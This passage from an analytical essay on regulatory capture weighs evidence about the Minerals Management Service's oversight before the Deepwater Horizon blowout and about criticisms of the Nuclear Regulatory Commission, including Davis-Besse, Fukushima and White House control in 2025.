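Several respondents believed the agency favored companies that employed its former staff. This fits the prediction that the revolving door makes regulators lenient, but it is only an impression, and testing it would require comparing how inspectors treated different companies. Gifts seem to have been a smaller concern by then, since 11% of respondents thought accepting them was still prevalent.

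The survey results warrant some caution. Salazar abolished MMS on June 18, so employees were answering questions about an agency that had just lost its name and much of its reputation. They had reason to blame their managers and a lack of money. More than a third did not reply, and with only 61 inspectors nationwide, each one who answered shifted the inspectors' percentages by at least 1.6 points. The inspector general's office also interpreted the results somewhat gloomily. Just over half of the inspectors called the program effective, but the office stressed that nearly half did not, a group that included those who answered "neutral."

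### Few fines and little follow-up

In 2009 inspectors issued 2,298 citations and referred 87 of them for possible fines. The Office of Inspector General counted 20 that led to payment. The agency collected $919,000 that year, about what a large facility could lose in a one-day shutdown. Cases took 13 months on average, and the office cited inspectors' thin documentation as one reason there were so few. Because Congress had capped the daily fine for each violation, a company could be fined far more for a danger that lasted weeks than for a sudden death. One company paid $800,000 for a hazard that lasted several days.

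MMS sparingly used its heavier sanction, shutting down a facility. Of the citations from 2009, 1,030 were eligible for a facility shutdown and 121 led to one. The board cautioned that determining whether inspectors should have ordered more shutdowns would require further analysis.

MMS rarely went back to check that operators had fixed violations. It documented 50 follow-up inspections in 2009, although a single visit might have covered several citations, and its database held no correction date for 48% of citations. To restart equipment after a shutdown, an operator needed permission from an MMS supervisor or, failing that, one of the agency's engineers. One inspector told investigators that operators kept calling until they found someone willing to give permission without seeing the repair. One company received 1,171 citations over five years. The agency could bar a persistently bad operator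 from running a facility, but it had done so only once in recent years.

Some of this would be expected from an understaffed agency with poor records. The regulator's failure to use its strongest powers is better evidence of leniency, but investigators did not establish why officials held back.

### Exemptions and internal scientists

The same weakness showed up in permitting. Since 2005 the Gulf region had approved 3,370 applications to drill, and one in five included at least one "departure," or permission to deviate from a regulation. Some departures allowed operators to test the blind shear ram every 14 days instead of every seven. The ram is part of the blowout preventer, the stack of valves on top of a well, and is supposed to cut the drill pipe and seal the well in an emergency. Testing it often meant moving the pipe, which took time. Operators had to justify such requests but often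 didn't, so investigators could not tell whether a delay was necessary or just convenient.

Workload made careful review harder. In the New Orleans district, applications to modify wells rose by 71% between 2005 and 2009, largely because of hurricane damage, and the backlog reached about 400. The inspector general's office found no evidence that the workload had led to improper approvals, but found that operators tried different district offices to get approvals. During the 2010 drilling suspension, one operator asked the New Orleans office for an exemption and was told to wait. It then got approval from the Houma office, and went ahead even after New Orleans refused the request again. The agency shut down the facility the next day.

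A second survey went to 193 employees who worked on environmental and cultural protection, and a little over half responded. Almost 70% agreed that the agency ensured protection of the environment and cultural resources, but nearly 20% said that someone had suppressed, ignored or distorted their scientific work at some point in their careers. One scientist's manager warned him that a finding of significant environmental impact would delay a lease sale and displease headquarters. The manager said that someone else would change the finding if he did not.

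Managers in the offshore program had a direct interest in speed because their appraisals depended partly on meeting deadlines for leasing or development. This incentive seems to have come more from the agency's duty to promote drilling than from anything a company did. But several employees said managers rejected environmental requests as too great a burden on industry, and in practice it would be hard to tell whether a manager was trying to meet a deadline or to spare companies that burden.

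### Rules and plans that came from the industry

MMS also depended on the industry for many of its technical rules. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, had written about 240 standards for offshore exploration and production, and MMS had incorporated 78 of them into its regulations. (API's *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (2011) gives 80 out of more than 235.) William Bettenberg, an early director of MMS, turned to industry for guidance when setting up the agency. He told The Washington Post (*How MMS's partnership with industry led to failure*) that many of the standards were good, but that the spill had convinced him he "didn't ask enough questions."

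A rule borrowed from an industry standard is not necessarily weak, because companies may ignore an API standard until the government adopts it and makes it binding. One agency official complained that a lack of technical expertise had kept MMS from adopting more of them. MMS did not have enough qualified staff to judge which standards were strict enough. This is a clear case of information capture, and it may have left the industry with fewer binding rules than a more expert agency would have written.

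Officials said they had considered for nearly 20 years whether to require operators to run a safety and environmental management system before they published a rule in 2010. Such a system commits a company to looking for hazards across its whole operation, not just passing equipment checks. API already had a similar program as a voluntary standard. The inspector general's office blamed the delay on a slow rulemaking process, in which a major rule could take five years or more. In the third chapter of its full report, the National Commission put more of the blame on industry and on skeptical political appointees, who had repeatedly held up the agency's attempts at broader safety regulation.

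According to the National Commission report's section on the MMS failure, MMS had no detailed requirements for testing the cement that seals a well, and it neither required a negative-pressure test nor specified how to run one. Crews can run this test before temporarily leaving a well, lowering the pressure inside to see whether oil or gas leaks in. The Deepwater Horizon crew ran it but misread the result, and the commission considered this a major contributor to the blowout.

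Operators wrote spill response plans of 400 to 700 pages, often nearly identical to one another, and MMS staff in the Gulf used a checklist to confirm that each required section was there. The staff did not consistently verify the estimate of the worst possible spill, on which the rest of the plan depended. The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) found that MMS had accepted a BP plan that listed walruses among the marine mammals of the Gulf of Mexico. The plan also did not discuss how to stop a deepwater blowout, but MMS did not require response plans to cover stopping a spill at its source.

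The agency also relied on operators to report their own accidents. At Lake Charles, investigators learned of a fire that started when workers connected a natural gas drain to an air conditioner's drain line. Although the operator's first description might not have prompted an MMS investigation, the district office investigated anyway, and the case ended in penalties of more than $400,000. But when the inspector general's office checked 25 recommendations from seven major accident investigations, MMS could show that it had carried out only one.

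### The National Commission's account

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling had six months to investigate the accident, the regulator and the response to the spill, and published its report in January 2011. Its view of MMS was harsher and more political than the Interior investigators' view. According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, the commission thought that MMS had an incentive to promote drilling "from birth," because it collected the revenue. Bob Graham, a co-chair, said that revenue had consistently come before safety and that the regulators were "consistently outmatched," as ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reported. MMS collected about $13 billion a year, or 95% of the Interior Department's revenue.

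The commission gave examples of the agency's deference to industry. MMS halved the required frequency of pressure tests on blowout preventers after companies argued that the equipment was more reliable than the rules implied. Later studies raised doubts about whether the devices would work in deep water, but MMS did not tighten the rules. Accepting the companies' argument may have been reasonable at first, since they know their own equipment best, but leaving the rule unchanged after those studies is much harder to defend.

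Some of the pressure on the regulator came from the White House, which used its political control in the industry's favor. In 2001 the vice president's energy report praised the environmental record of offshore exploration and production and directed the Interior Department to consider economic incentives for development. The president immediately ordered agencies to speed up energy projects.

The remark to the commission's staff that industry had ten times the agency's expertise concerned only the containment of the spill, though people sometimes quote it as a general verdict on MMS. The two inspectors who said they would have hired an oil major were also talking only about containment, according to Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010). An agency could be far behind the companies at containing a spill and still know how to inspect a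 platform. But the commission itself needed industry's help, and Chevron performed the cement tests that the commissioners described as critical to their investigation.

Randall Luthi, who directed MMS from 2007 to 2009, rejected the commission's claim that problems ran through the whole industry. He pointed out in Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel* that companies had drilled more than 43,000 wells in the Gulf without a comparable accident. Luthi was defending a system he had helped to run, and a long record without a disaster reveals little about how close companies came to one. Still, most companies under this regulator did not have a major blowout, however weakly it enforced its rules.

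### The limits of an inquiry after a disaster

Salazar asked his investigators for deficiencies at MMS, and they concentrated on finding them. Nobody searched a comparable agency as intensively in a year when nothing had gone wrong, so it is hard to know how unusual MMS was. The Safety Oversight Board had staff compare MMS's procedures with those of other safety regulators, but they did not compare how well the agencies prevented accidents. They found, for example, that the NRC and the Mine Safety and Health Administration rotated inspectors among facilities to help keep them independent.

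The findings also went out of date quickly. In June 2010 the regulator's Gulf region barred inspectors from visiting operators they had worked for or had personal ties to, though the ban did not cover accident investigations. The inspector general's office said in December that it would expect different results if it looked again.

The Interior team interviewed the agency's own employees, so it learned how pressure felt to inspectors but not what companies intended. Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that firms deliberately moved policy away from the public interest. Gifts and complaints to managers suggest an attempt to influence inspectors, and the lobbying against new rules was clearly deliberate. But most of the failures in training, record-keeping and follow-up were not obviously caused by anyone outside the agency.

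Citations fell from 2,723 in 2006 to 1,704 in 2008, but the reason is unclear without an independent count of violations. Inspectors may have become more lenient or checked fewer components, or platforms may have become safer. Telling these explanations apart would have required a second inspector to check the same platforms at the time.

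## Whether capture caused the Deepwater Horizon blowout

MMS was a weak regulator, but that does not show that its weakness caused the blowout, or that its ties to industry made it weak. Capture explains the accident only if those ties led MMS to favor the companies and therefore to apply weaker rules or reviews than an independent agency would have. It must also be true that stronger rules or reviews could have changed what BP, Transocean and Halliburton did in the last days at the Macondo well.

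### The links in the capture account

There is plenty of evidence of ties between the regulators and the oil industry. *Case Study* (Mulligan, 2011) quotes Larry Williamson, the Lake Charles district manager, as saying "we're all oil industry" and that almost all of his inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms. Chris Oynes held top posts in the Gulf office for nearly 20 years before he took charge of the national offshore program in 2007. While he was regional director, his deputy, his chief of staff and two regional supervisors left for jobs in industry. For years he told associates that an oil spill was "all but impossible."

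A culturally captured official might talk this way, but an independent regulator might also have become complacent after decades without a big spill. Oynes also started a federal prosecution that won $49 million from Shell, which had been burning natural gas it considered too expensive to bring ashore. The case was about wasted gas and unpaid royalties, so it shows he would confront a major company over money, but not necessarily over safety.

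The evidence that these ties weakened the rules is more mixed. Industry resisted stricter regulation, and the White House sometimes took its side. In *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*, the commission's co-chairs, Graham and Reilly (2011), told a House committee that politicians' demand for lease revenue and industry's demand for faster permits had often combined to make safety a lower priority for the agency. However, it is hard to connect this pressure to the rules that were missing at Macondo. The lack of a rule on negative-pressure tests, for example, would be good evidence of capture if companies had blocked one, but not if nobody at MMS had thought to write one.

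The chief counsel of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill published a separate report on the well. Its chapter on regulation lists such gaps but does not trace them to lobbying. His team also considered whether ethical lapses at MMS had helped cause the blowout and found no evidence that they had. That leaves very little support for the simplest account of capture, in which gifts made regulators lenient and their leniency led to the disaster.

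The National Commission thought that responsibility was "best not assigned to MMS alone," because people in both industry and government had long resisted stronger oversight. Its report adds that even with enough money and political support to write better rules, MMS would have lacked staff trained to enforce them.

### Carrigan's explanation

Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* gives elected officials a much larger role. Until 1982 the US Geological Survey collected the government's oil and gas royalties through 11 regional offices, and an independent commission accused it of losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Interior Secretary James Watt created MMS to collect royalties properly and also made it responsible for offshore leasing and safety. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lobbied to combine even more functions in one agency.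 Few people worried at the time that these missions would conflict.

Carrigan disputes the view, common among commentators after the spill, that collecting revenue gave MMS a reason not to hold up production. He argues that the revenue staff and the inspectors barely worked together. Throughout the agency's life, the revenue staff were mostly tax and business specialists in Colorado, while most of the engineers and inspectors were in Louisiana. The two groups had trouble even sharing data on oil production. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* reports his conclusion that, if anything, regulation impeded revenue collection. Congress and its auditors also complained mostly about revenue collection. From 1986 to 2009, GAO issued 34 reports on that subject, seven on offshore management and eight on both.

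This is a good answer to the claim that tax collectors corrupted the inspectors, but MMS had other conflicts. It had deliberately combined leasing and safety in one program. Oynes, who presided over lease auctions, also ran the regional office that oversaw drilling. The revenue mission could also harm safety by taking up the director's time. Mulligan notes that every MMS director for at least 15 years had freely admitted that revenue dominated his or her attention.

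Carrigan also argues that congressional oversight would probably have exposed the problem if revenue collection had been undermining safety. His own figures make that doubtful. Between 1982 and 1995, MMS employees testified at 22 hearings that dealt substantially with offshore regulation. Between 1996 and 2009 they testified at only one, and it was mainly about drilling on land. Carrigan has also found that federal agencies that combine regulation with other work perform worse on average, though he thinks this may be because it is hard to coordinate tasks while balancing conflicting goals.

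His own explanation is that MMS promoted drilling because politicians and the public wanted it to. President Clinton's program to reinvent government prompted the agency to try more cooperative ways of regulating. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on new deepwater leases in much of the Gulf, although the technology to drill there safely did not yet exist, and record lease sales followed in 1997 and 1998. A 2006 law required MMS to try to lease 8.3 million acres within a year. President Bush opened nearly all federal waters to exploration in 2008, and President Obama announced a further expansion on March 31, 2010. Less than three weeks before the blowout, Obama said that "oil rigs today generally don't cause spills."

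Public opinion had moved the same way. In April 1990, Americans favored protecting the environment over economic growth by almost four to one in a Gallup poll. By early 2010, growth led by 15 percentage points. The safety record seemed to justify confidence in offshore drilling. Offshore operations in federal waters had spilled about 121,000 barrels in the 35 years before 2010, compared with more than 430,000 in the ten years before that.

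If Carrigan is right, much of what looks like capture was political control, and MMS was doing what elected politicians asked. But the politicians may have asked partly because the industry lobbied them, and Carrigan agrees that the industry supported more production. The polls also don't show what people thought about inspections, and someone who wants more offshore drilling can still want a competent official to check the cement.

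Carrigan doubts that separating revenue from regulation would do much to prevent another spill, and the details of Macondo support his view. The New Orleans district had one drilling engineer to review permits, and he handled several hundred a year, including BP's applications for this well. Moving the revenue accountants in Colorado to another agency would not have given the engineer more time or training. Separating leasing from safety might have reduced the pressure on his office to work quickly, but he would still have applied the same rules.

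### What a better inspector could have stopped

By April 20, BP had finished drilling and was sealing the well so that it could return later to produce oil. The rig cost about $533,000 a day, the work was at least 38 days behind schedule, and BP had spent more than $142 million on a well it had budgeted at $96 million. The chief counsel's team listed nine decisions that had increased the risk and found that a less risky alternative had been available for each. Seven of the nine saved time. The list shows MMS approval for only one, BP's decision to set a cement plug unusually deep in the well.

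Federal rules normally required the top of such a plug to be no more than 1,000 feet below the seabed. On April 16 BP asked to put it 3,000 feet down. (The commission's main report gives 3,300 feet, about the depth of the bottom of the 300-foot plug.) BP explained in 40 words that it wanted to avoid damaging the spot for a lockdown sleeve, which holds the well's inner pipe in place, and that a longer plug would compensate for the extra depth. MMS could agree only if this was at least as safe as the normal method. An official spoke with BP and approved the request in less than 90 minutes. He later admitted he had no training or expertise in lockdown sleeves.

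This was probably the regulator's best opportunity to prevent the blowout. A well-trained engineer would have asked what would hold back the oil and gas while the crew prepared to set the plug. Drilling mud, a heavy fluid, had been helping to do this, but BP planned to replace 8,300 feet of it with much lighter seawater before setting the plug. The cement at the bottom would then be the only barrier inside the well, and it turned out to be faulty. If MMS had insisted on a second barrier before the crew removed the mud, the well might have held. Merely enforcing the 1,000-foot limit would have allowed the crew to leave about 2,000 more feet of mud in place, which would have helped, though perhaps not enough to prevent the blowout.

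However, BP kept revising its instructions after the approval. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which later took over offshore inspections from MMS, collected the different versions of the negative-pressure test in *Negative Test Protocols*. They include one sent on April 18 and two sent on April 20, the day of the blowout. An official who studied the plan carefully on April 16 would have seen none of these.

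The chief counsel considered the lack of any rule on negative-pressure tests the most notable gap in the regulations. But BP had told MMS that it would run one, and the crew did, so a rule that only required a test would have changed nothing. A rule that defined a passing result might have made a difference, although the crew would still have had to apply it correctly with no inspector on board. BP had a room in Houston that displayed live data from the well, but the company didn't require anyone to watch the screens.

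An inspector had a better chance of catching a problem with the blowout preventer, which failed to seal the well. The rules called for taking it apart and inspecting it every three to five years. The manufacturer had last certified its main parts in December 2000, and a 2009 BP audit had noted overdue components. MMS did not mention the overdue components when it inspected the rig on April 1, 2010, possibly because the inspectors' checklist did not include them. Enforcing the rule could have taken the rig out of service for repairs, but those repairs might not have fixed whatever kept the preventer from sealing the well.

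MMS had also relaxed its requirements for this equipment. BSEE's *APD Departures at the Macondo Well* shows that in May 2009 MMS gave BP one of its exemptions from weekly tests of the preventer's rams. MMS later let BP test several parts of the preventer at lower pressures than the rules called for, in line with industry practice. But a fully captured agency would have had little reason to refuse BP's request to delay a scheduled test, and MMS refused it on March 10, 2010, even though BP argued that testing then could make it lose more drilling fluid into the rock.

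Catching mistakes in the paperwork would not necessarily have made the well safer. In three applications filed on April 14 and 15, BP listed a cement volume that came to only 26 barrels, far too little to meet the rules, and MMS approved all three. But BP planned to pump 60 barrels, so a more attentive reviewer would have corrected the form without changing the cement job. The more serious questions were whether BP's cement mixture was stable and whether the pipe was properly centered in the hole. MMS did not require companies to test the mixture, or even to disclose that they were using foamed cement, as BP was.

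Some MMS staff recognized risks in the well's design. They kept quiet because they thought their job was to check compliance with specific rules, and one worried about being blamed if a different design he recommended caused problems. An honest inspector with the same rules, training and workload would therefore probably have let the work go ahead. The chief counsel concluded that just putting more inspectors on the rig "would not have prevented this blowout."

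A more expert regulator might have prevented the blowout, especially if it had the power to demand a second barrier. The Deepwater Horizon Study Group's *Investigation of the Macondo Well Blowout Disaster* concluded that the accident could have been prevented if the companies had followed existing progressive guidelines and practices. The official who approved the plug depended on BP to explain why it was necessary. This dependence was information capture, and it removed one real chance to stop the blowout. But the companies made most of the fatal decisions without asking the regulator, so capture was only part of the cause.

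### Britain and Norway

Britain had already taken offshore safety away from the department that promoted drilling. In July 1988 an explosion on Occidental Petroleum's Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The official inquiry blamed the company's training and safety procedures, the Los Angeles Times reported in *British Report Faults Oxy for '88 Rig Blast* (1990). The Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that the inquiry also sharply criticized the Department of Energy's safety inspectorate, and that the department would lose responsibility for offshore safety. That responsibility went to the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in general. Norway also has a safety authority separate from the body that manages its oil resources.

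Workers in European waters seem to have been much safer than those in the Gulf. From 2004 to 2009, deaths per hour worked were more than four times higher in the American offshore industry than in Europe, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. ENR reported that Reilly gave the American rate as five deaths per 100 million hours, compared with one in the North Sea and elsewhere in Europe. The figures end before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, so the American rate does not include its 11 deaths. The commission argued that offshore work is not inherently this dangerous, since even a single company's approach to safety varied by location.

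Still, these figures are poor evidence about blowouts. Graham and Reilly noted that the United States had the highest reported death rate among its peers but the lowest reported injury rate, which suggests that companies there left many injuries unreported. Deaths are harder to hide, but they are rare, so one disaster can greatly change the average. At one death per 100 million hours, it would take 16.7 billion hours of work to reach the number of deaths on Piper Alpha. In an ordinary year the death rate mostly reflects accidents such as falls, and a company can reduce those without getting better at controlling wells. BP, for instance, tracked injuries closely but had no systematic way to measure how its employees' decisions affected the risk of a blowout.

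Britain also changed its rules soon after it changed its regulator, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), regulations that came into force in 1992 required each offshore installation to have a safety case, a document in which the operator identifies the main hazards and explains how it will control them. This makes the company do much of the analysis, but the regulator still needs enough expertise to recognize a bad safety case. Australia largely adopted the same approach after Piper Alpha, but its Montara platform blew out in August 2009 when oil and gas came up through the cement at the bottom of the well. In May 2010 the crew of Norway's Gullfaks C platform temporarily lost control of a well because of a hole in its casing.

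A separate regulator is not always transparent. In *Macondo and the Presidential Commission*, Fitzsimmons criticizes the Health and Safety Executive over an "eerily similar" North Sea incident four months before Macondo that took eight months to become public. An official at Norway's safety authority, Havtil, said in its *Dialogue* (2018) that serious incidents on the Norwegian shelf still exposed failings in planning, expertise and management.

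### After the break-up of MMS

Salazar's May 2010 order divided MMS into three. The revenue office separated that October, and by the end of 2011 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management was handling leasing and BSEE was handling safety. Carrigan points out that no bill introduced before the spill to restructure MMS proposed breaking it up, and that one would have given it more to do.

The split was a poor test of whether conflicting missions had weakened enforcement, because the new bureaus worked much as the old program had. According to Carrigan, GAO found in July 2012 that the bureaus used the same computer system and still shared a New Orleans office. One senior official said staff could "walk down the hall" to settle issues with colleagues in the other bureau. Planners had identified 49 points at which the two bureaus depended on each other. GAO also reported less than a year after the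 split, too early to tell whether safety had improved.

Carrigan calls the break-up largely symbolic and sees some merit in that. Public concern faded quickly, and he thinks a more drastic reorganization might have locked in policies that people soon stopped wanting. In a March 2011 Gallup poll, respondents favored prioritizing economic growth over the environment by 18 points, a wider margin than before the spill. But public attention is a poor guide to how much safety regulation an industry needs, since the public and Congress had also paid little attention before 2010, while drilling moved into deeper and more dangerous water.

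The commission had wanted a more independent safety authority, with a fixed-term director and funding from industry fees. Salazar could not make all of these changes himself because some required an act of Congress. BSEE remained part of the Interior Department.

The new rules dealt more directly with what had gone wrong at Macondo. MMS first tried to tighten its requirements with a notice in June 2010, but a federal court declared it unlawful because the agency had skipped the required public comment. An interim rule that October made negative-pressure tests compulsory and required companies to submit their test procedures and pass criteria in advance. It also required more testing of blowout preventers and required outside engineers to check well designs. The final version, from BSEE (2012), took effect on October 22, 2012. A rule in April 2013 gave everyone working offshore the authority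 to stop a dangerous operation.

These rules closed several of the gaps the chief counsel had identified, but the regulator still needed the industry's help to apply them. The 2010 rule on safety management adopted the American Petroleum Institute's program, and the 2013 rule required independent audits of how companies carried it out. The Center for Offshore Safety, which the industry funded and placed within the American Petroleum Institute, began work on certifying the auditors. In May 2013 the Interior Department announced its own institute at Texas A&M University to give the government independent advice and train its offshore staff in the latest technology.

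## Opposed criticisms of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, more than three decades before Salazar broke up MMS. A 1974 law abolished the commission and gave its safety work to the NRC, which opened in January 1975. Promotion later passed to the Department of Energy. Five commissioners run the NRC on staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Despite this design, some critics accuse the NRC of serving the nuclear industry and others of stifling it.

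### A hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

The best-documented charge of leniency concerns FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In reactors of this type, control rods enter the steel reactor vessel through nozzles in its lid (the head). The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can eat through steel if it leaks. In 1993 the industry concluded that leaking nozzles were unlikely to cause serious corrosion, because someone would notice the leak first. The NRC agreed, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*.

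GAO's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant* (2004) includes a photograph of the rust and boric acid that the NRC's resident inspector saw on the reactor vessel head during a refueling shutdown in 2000. The plant restarted anyway. The NRC's inspector general, Bell (2004), noted in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* that NRC managers later accepted that the agency's work during that shutdown showed an "institutional failure."

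In August 2001 the NRC was worried about a different danger. A crack around a nozzle could let the pressure inside the vessel shoot the nozzle out, and cooling water would escape through the opening. The agency told the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why it was safe to wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until March 31, 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the plant and sent it to the commissioners on November 21. Eight days later, the head of the NRC's reactor office decided that the plant could run until February 16 if FirstEnergy took extra precautions.

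The inspection found cracked nozzles. In March 2002 it led to the discovery that boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the pressure. GAO called this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

Bell reported in December 2002 that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on the company. None of his five findings involved a bribe or a job offer. The NRC had an official goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on plant operators, and Bell thought the staff had pursued it at the expense of timely inspections. He also found that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of a safety problem before shutting down a plant, although it was supposed to act whenever it lacked reasonable assurance that the plant was safe.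 Requiring absolute proof would have moved the burden of proof from the operator to the regulator.

The five commissioners unanimously rejected most of this criticism. Their chairman, Meserve (2003), replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* that the agency's experts had all agreed that cracked nozzles posed no significant danger during the extra weeks. Bell had not challenged their analysis, and the cracks turned out to be within the range they had predicted. The staff also had not known about the hole. According to Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002), they would have shut the plant immediately if they had. The commissioners conceded only that the staff should have documented the decision sooner and made sure both sides understood the extra precautions.

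The commissioners were right that it was unfair to judge the delay by a hole the staff did not know about. But February 16 fell almost exactly halfway between the NRC's deadline and the date FirstEnergy wanted, which looks more like a bargain than a safety calculation. The original deadline was somewhat arbitrary too. Bell found that the staff had chosen December 31 because it gave plants five months to prepare, and that they struggled to explain why it was any safer than January 1, an objection a company can raise against almost any deadline.

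The staff's analysis also depended on what FirstEnergy told them. In 2006 the company's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC to keep the plant running. Davis-Besse is therefore better evidence of information capture than of regulators knowingly putting a company's profits ahead of safety. Sticking to the December deadline would have exposed the hole only about seven weeks earlier, so the NRC's failure to follow up on the rust in 2000 probably mattered more.

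NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, drew a harsher conclusion, arguing that the NRC had shelved well-founded safety concerns and that the inspection had confirmed them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, later published yearly reviews of the NRC's work. Its review of 2010 counted 14 "near misses," events serious enough for the NRC to send a special inspection team. Those counts show that plants kept having problems, but they are weak evidence that the NRC was lenient, because they include only cases where it responded.

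### The case that the NRC is too cautious

Reformers complain mostly about how the NRC treats new reactors. Reviewing an application could take five years (Fletcher, 2026, *How The U.S. Is Removing Regulatory Hurdles To Increase Nuclear Power*). The agency bills applicants by the hour, so a slow review also raises their fees. NuScale, which develops small reactors, said in 2020 that it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labor preparing its design for NRC approval. Some of that went to design work that any careful company would have had to do, but few start-ups can raise that much money before they know whether they will be allowed to build.

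Some of the delay had little to do with engineering. Stein found in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that since 2019 the commissioners had taken an average of 270 days to vote on policies and rules sent by their staff. Their own procedures allowed 18 to 60 days, a limit they met only a fifth of the time. One cybersecurity rule, proposed in 2017, waited until the agency withdrew it in 2025. Because three commissioners have to vote before the NRC can act, a single member of a shorthanded commission can block a decision by not voting. These delays are hard to defend as caution, because no one is doing safety analysis while a finished document waits for a vote.

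Congress agreed that the agency needed to change. A 2019 law required the NRC to measure its performance and develop a licensing path for new kinds of reactors. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed with large majorities from both parties, directed the agency to help bring civilian nuclear technology into use while continuing to protect the public. This gave the NRC a little of the double mission that Congress had tried to end in 1974. If the public interest is whatever Congress has enacted, as Carpenter suggests, faster licensing under this law is not capture.

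It is less clear that the NRC stopped companies from building reactors. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists blames cheap natural gas and a lack of financing. He describes the recent changes as an experiment to test whether overregulation was the obstacle.

### What would count against each side

The charges of leniency and excess caution are compatible. The evidence of leniency comes mainly from running plants, where a shutdown costs the owner money every day, while the evidence of excess caution comes mainly from applicants waiting for licenses. An agency that was lenient with existing operators and slow to license newcomers would look to Stigler as if the existing operators had captured it. But that explanation needs evidence that the operators wanted slow licensing, and their trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, has publicly welcomed faster reviews.

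If the NRC regularly forced costly repairs that operators opposed, before anything had gone wrong, that would be good reason to drop the charge that it is lenient. The Union of Concerned Scientists deserves some credit for also describing, in its yearly reviews, cases in which the NRC had done well. A long run without accidents would be weaker evidence against the charge, because Davis-Besse had no accident even though acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel head in one place. Only statistical comparisons across many inspections could show whether Davis-Besse was typical.

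Reformers would have to reconsider if well-prepared applicants moved quickly under the old rules, or if licensing became much faster and companies still did not build. There is some evidence for the first. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarizes a private discussion among former NRC commissioners and senior staff. One participant thought that established applicants such as TerraPower and Kairos were content with the agency, and that the hostility came from start-ups that were not working with it. This is one former official's impression, reported secondhand, but the applicants' records would be easy enough to check.

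The results of Lyman's experiment will be difficult to interpret, because technology companies now want large amounts of electricity for AI and Congress has put $3 billion into demonstrating advanced reactors. If construction booms, both sides will be able to explain it in a way that fits their own view.

### Fukushima's regulator

Japan had the kind of regulator that the 1974 law was meant to prevent. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up an independent inquiry under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician and former president of the Science Council of Japan. The inquiry interviewed more than 1,100 people and concluded in its July 2012 report that the accident was man-made and that the operators had captured their regulators.

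The safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and its officials knew less about reactors than TEPCO, the company that owned the plant. The inquiry found that TEPCO's greater expertise had reversed the relation between regulator and regulated. The company could influence which rules the agency adopted and delay those it disliked. The agency and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could knock out all the plant's power, but the agency did not make TEPCO fix the problem.

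This is the strongest official finding of information capture in any of these cases. But Japan's regulator both lacked knowledge and belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power, so the finding doesn't show how much each problem contributed. Moving a regulator out of such a ministry doesn't give it its own source of information. The NRC was free of the promotional conflict for most of its history and had far more technical staff, yet it accepted the industry's view of boric acid in 1993 and FirstEnergy's account of its plant in 2001.

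The industry's influence eventually did it serious harm. One of the former NRC officials in Bowen and Ponangi's discussion noted that Japan took years to restart even a quarter of the reactors that had been running at the start of 2011.

### The White House takes control

In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews rules from ordinary departments. The NRC told Camacho (2026, *How the NRC lost its independence*) that the president decides if it and that office cannot agree. The NRC now publishes its draft rules only after the two have agreed, which has sometimes caused delays. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion energy in May 2025, but the White House was still reviewing it the following February.

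Executive Order 14300, which Trump signed on May 23, 2025, dealt only with the NRC. It required a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations, with proposals due in nine months and final rules in 18, and it set deadlines of 18 months for reactor reviews. Three weeks later, the White House fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson by email, the first time a president had dismissed a sitting NRC commissioner. Hanson, a Democrat, had spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce. The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the White House alleged none of these.

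Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner who had long wanted faster licensing, resigned that summer, citing family reasons. Two people told Camacho that she had hinted at other motives, either protest or a wish to leave before Trump fired her. If they are right, supporting the industry's aims was not enough to keep a commissioner in the White House's favor.

Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the agency lost more than 500 of its roughly 2,800 staff during 2025, according to *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026). Those who left included the executive director, the general counsel and many of the most senior technical experts. An agency short of experts has to take more of applicants' claims on trust, so losses like these could lead to information capture even if nobody intends it.

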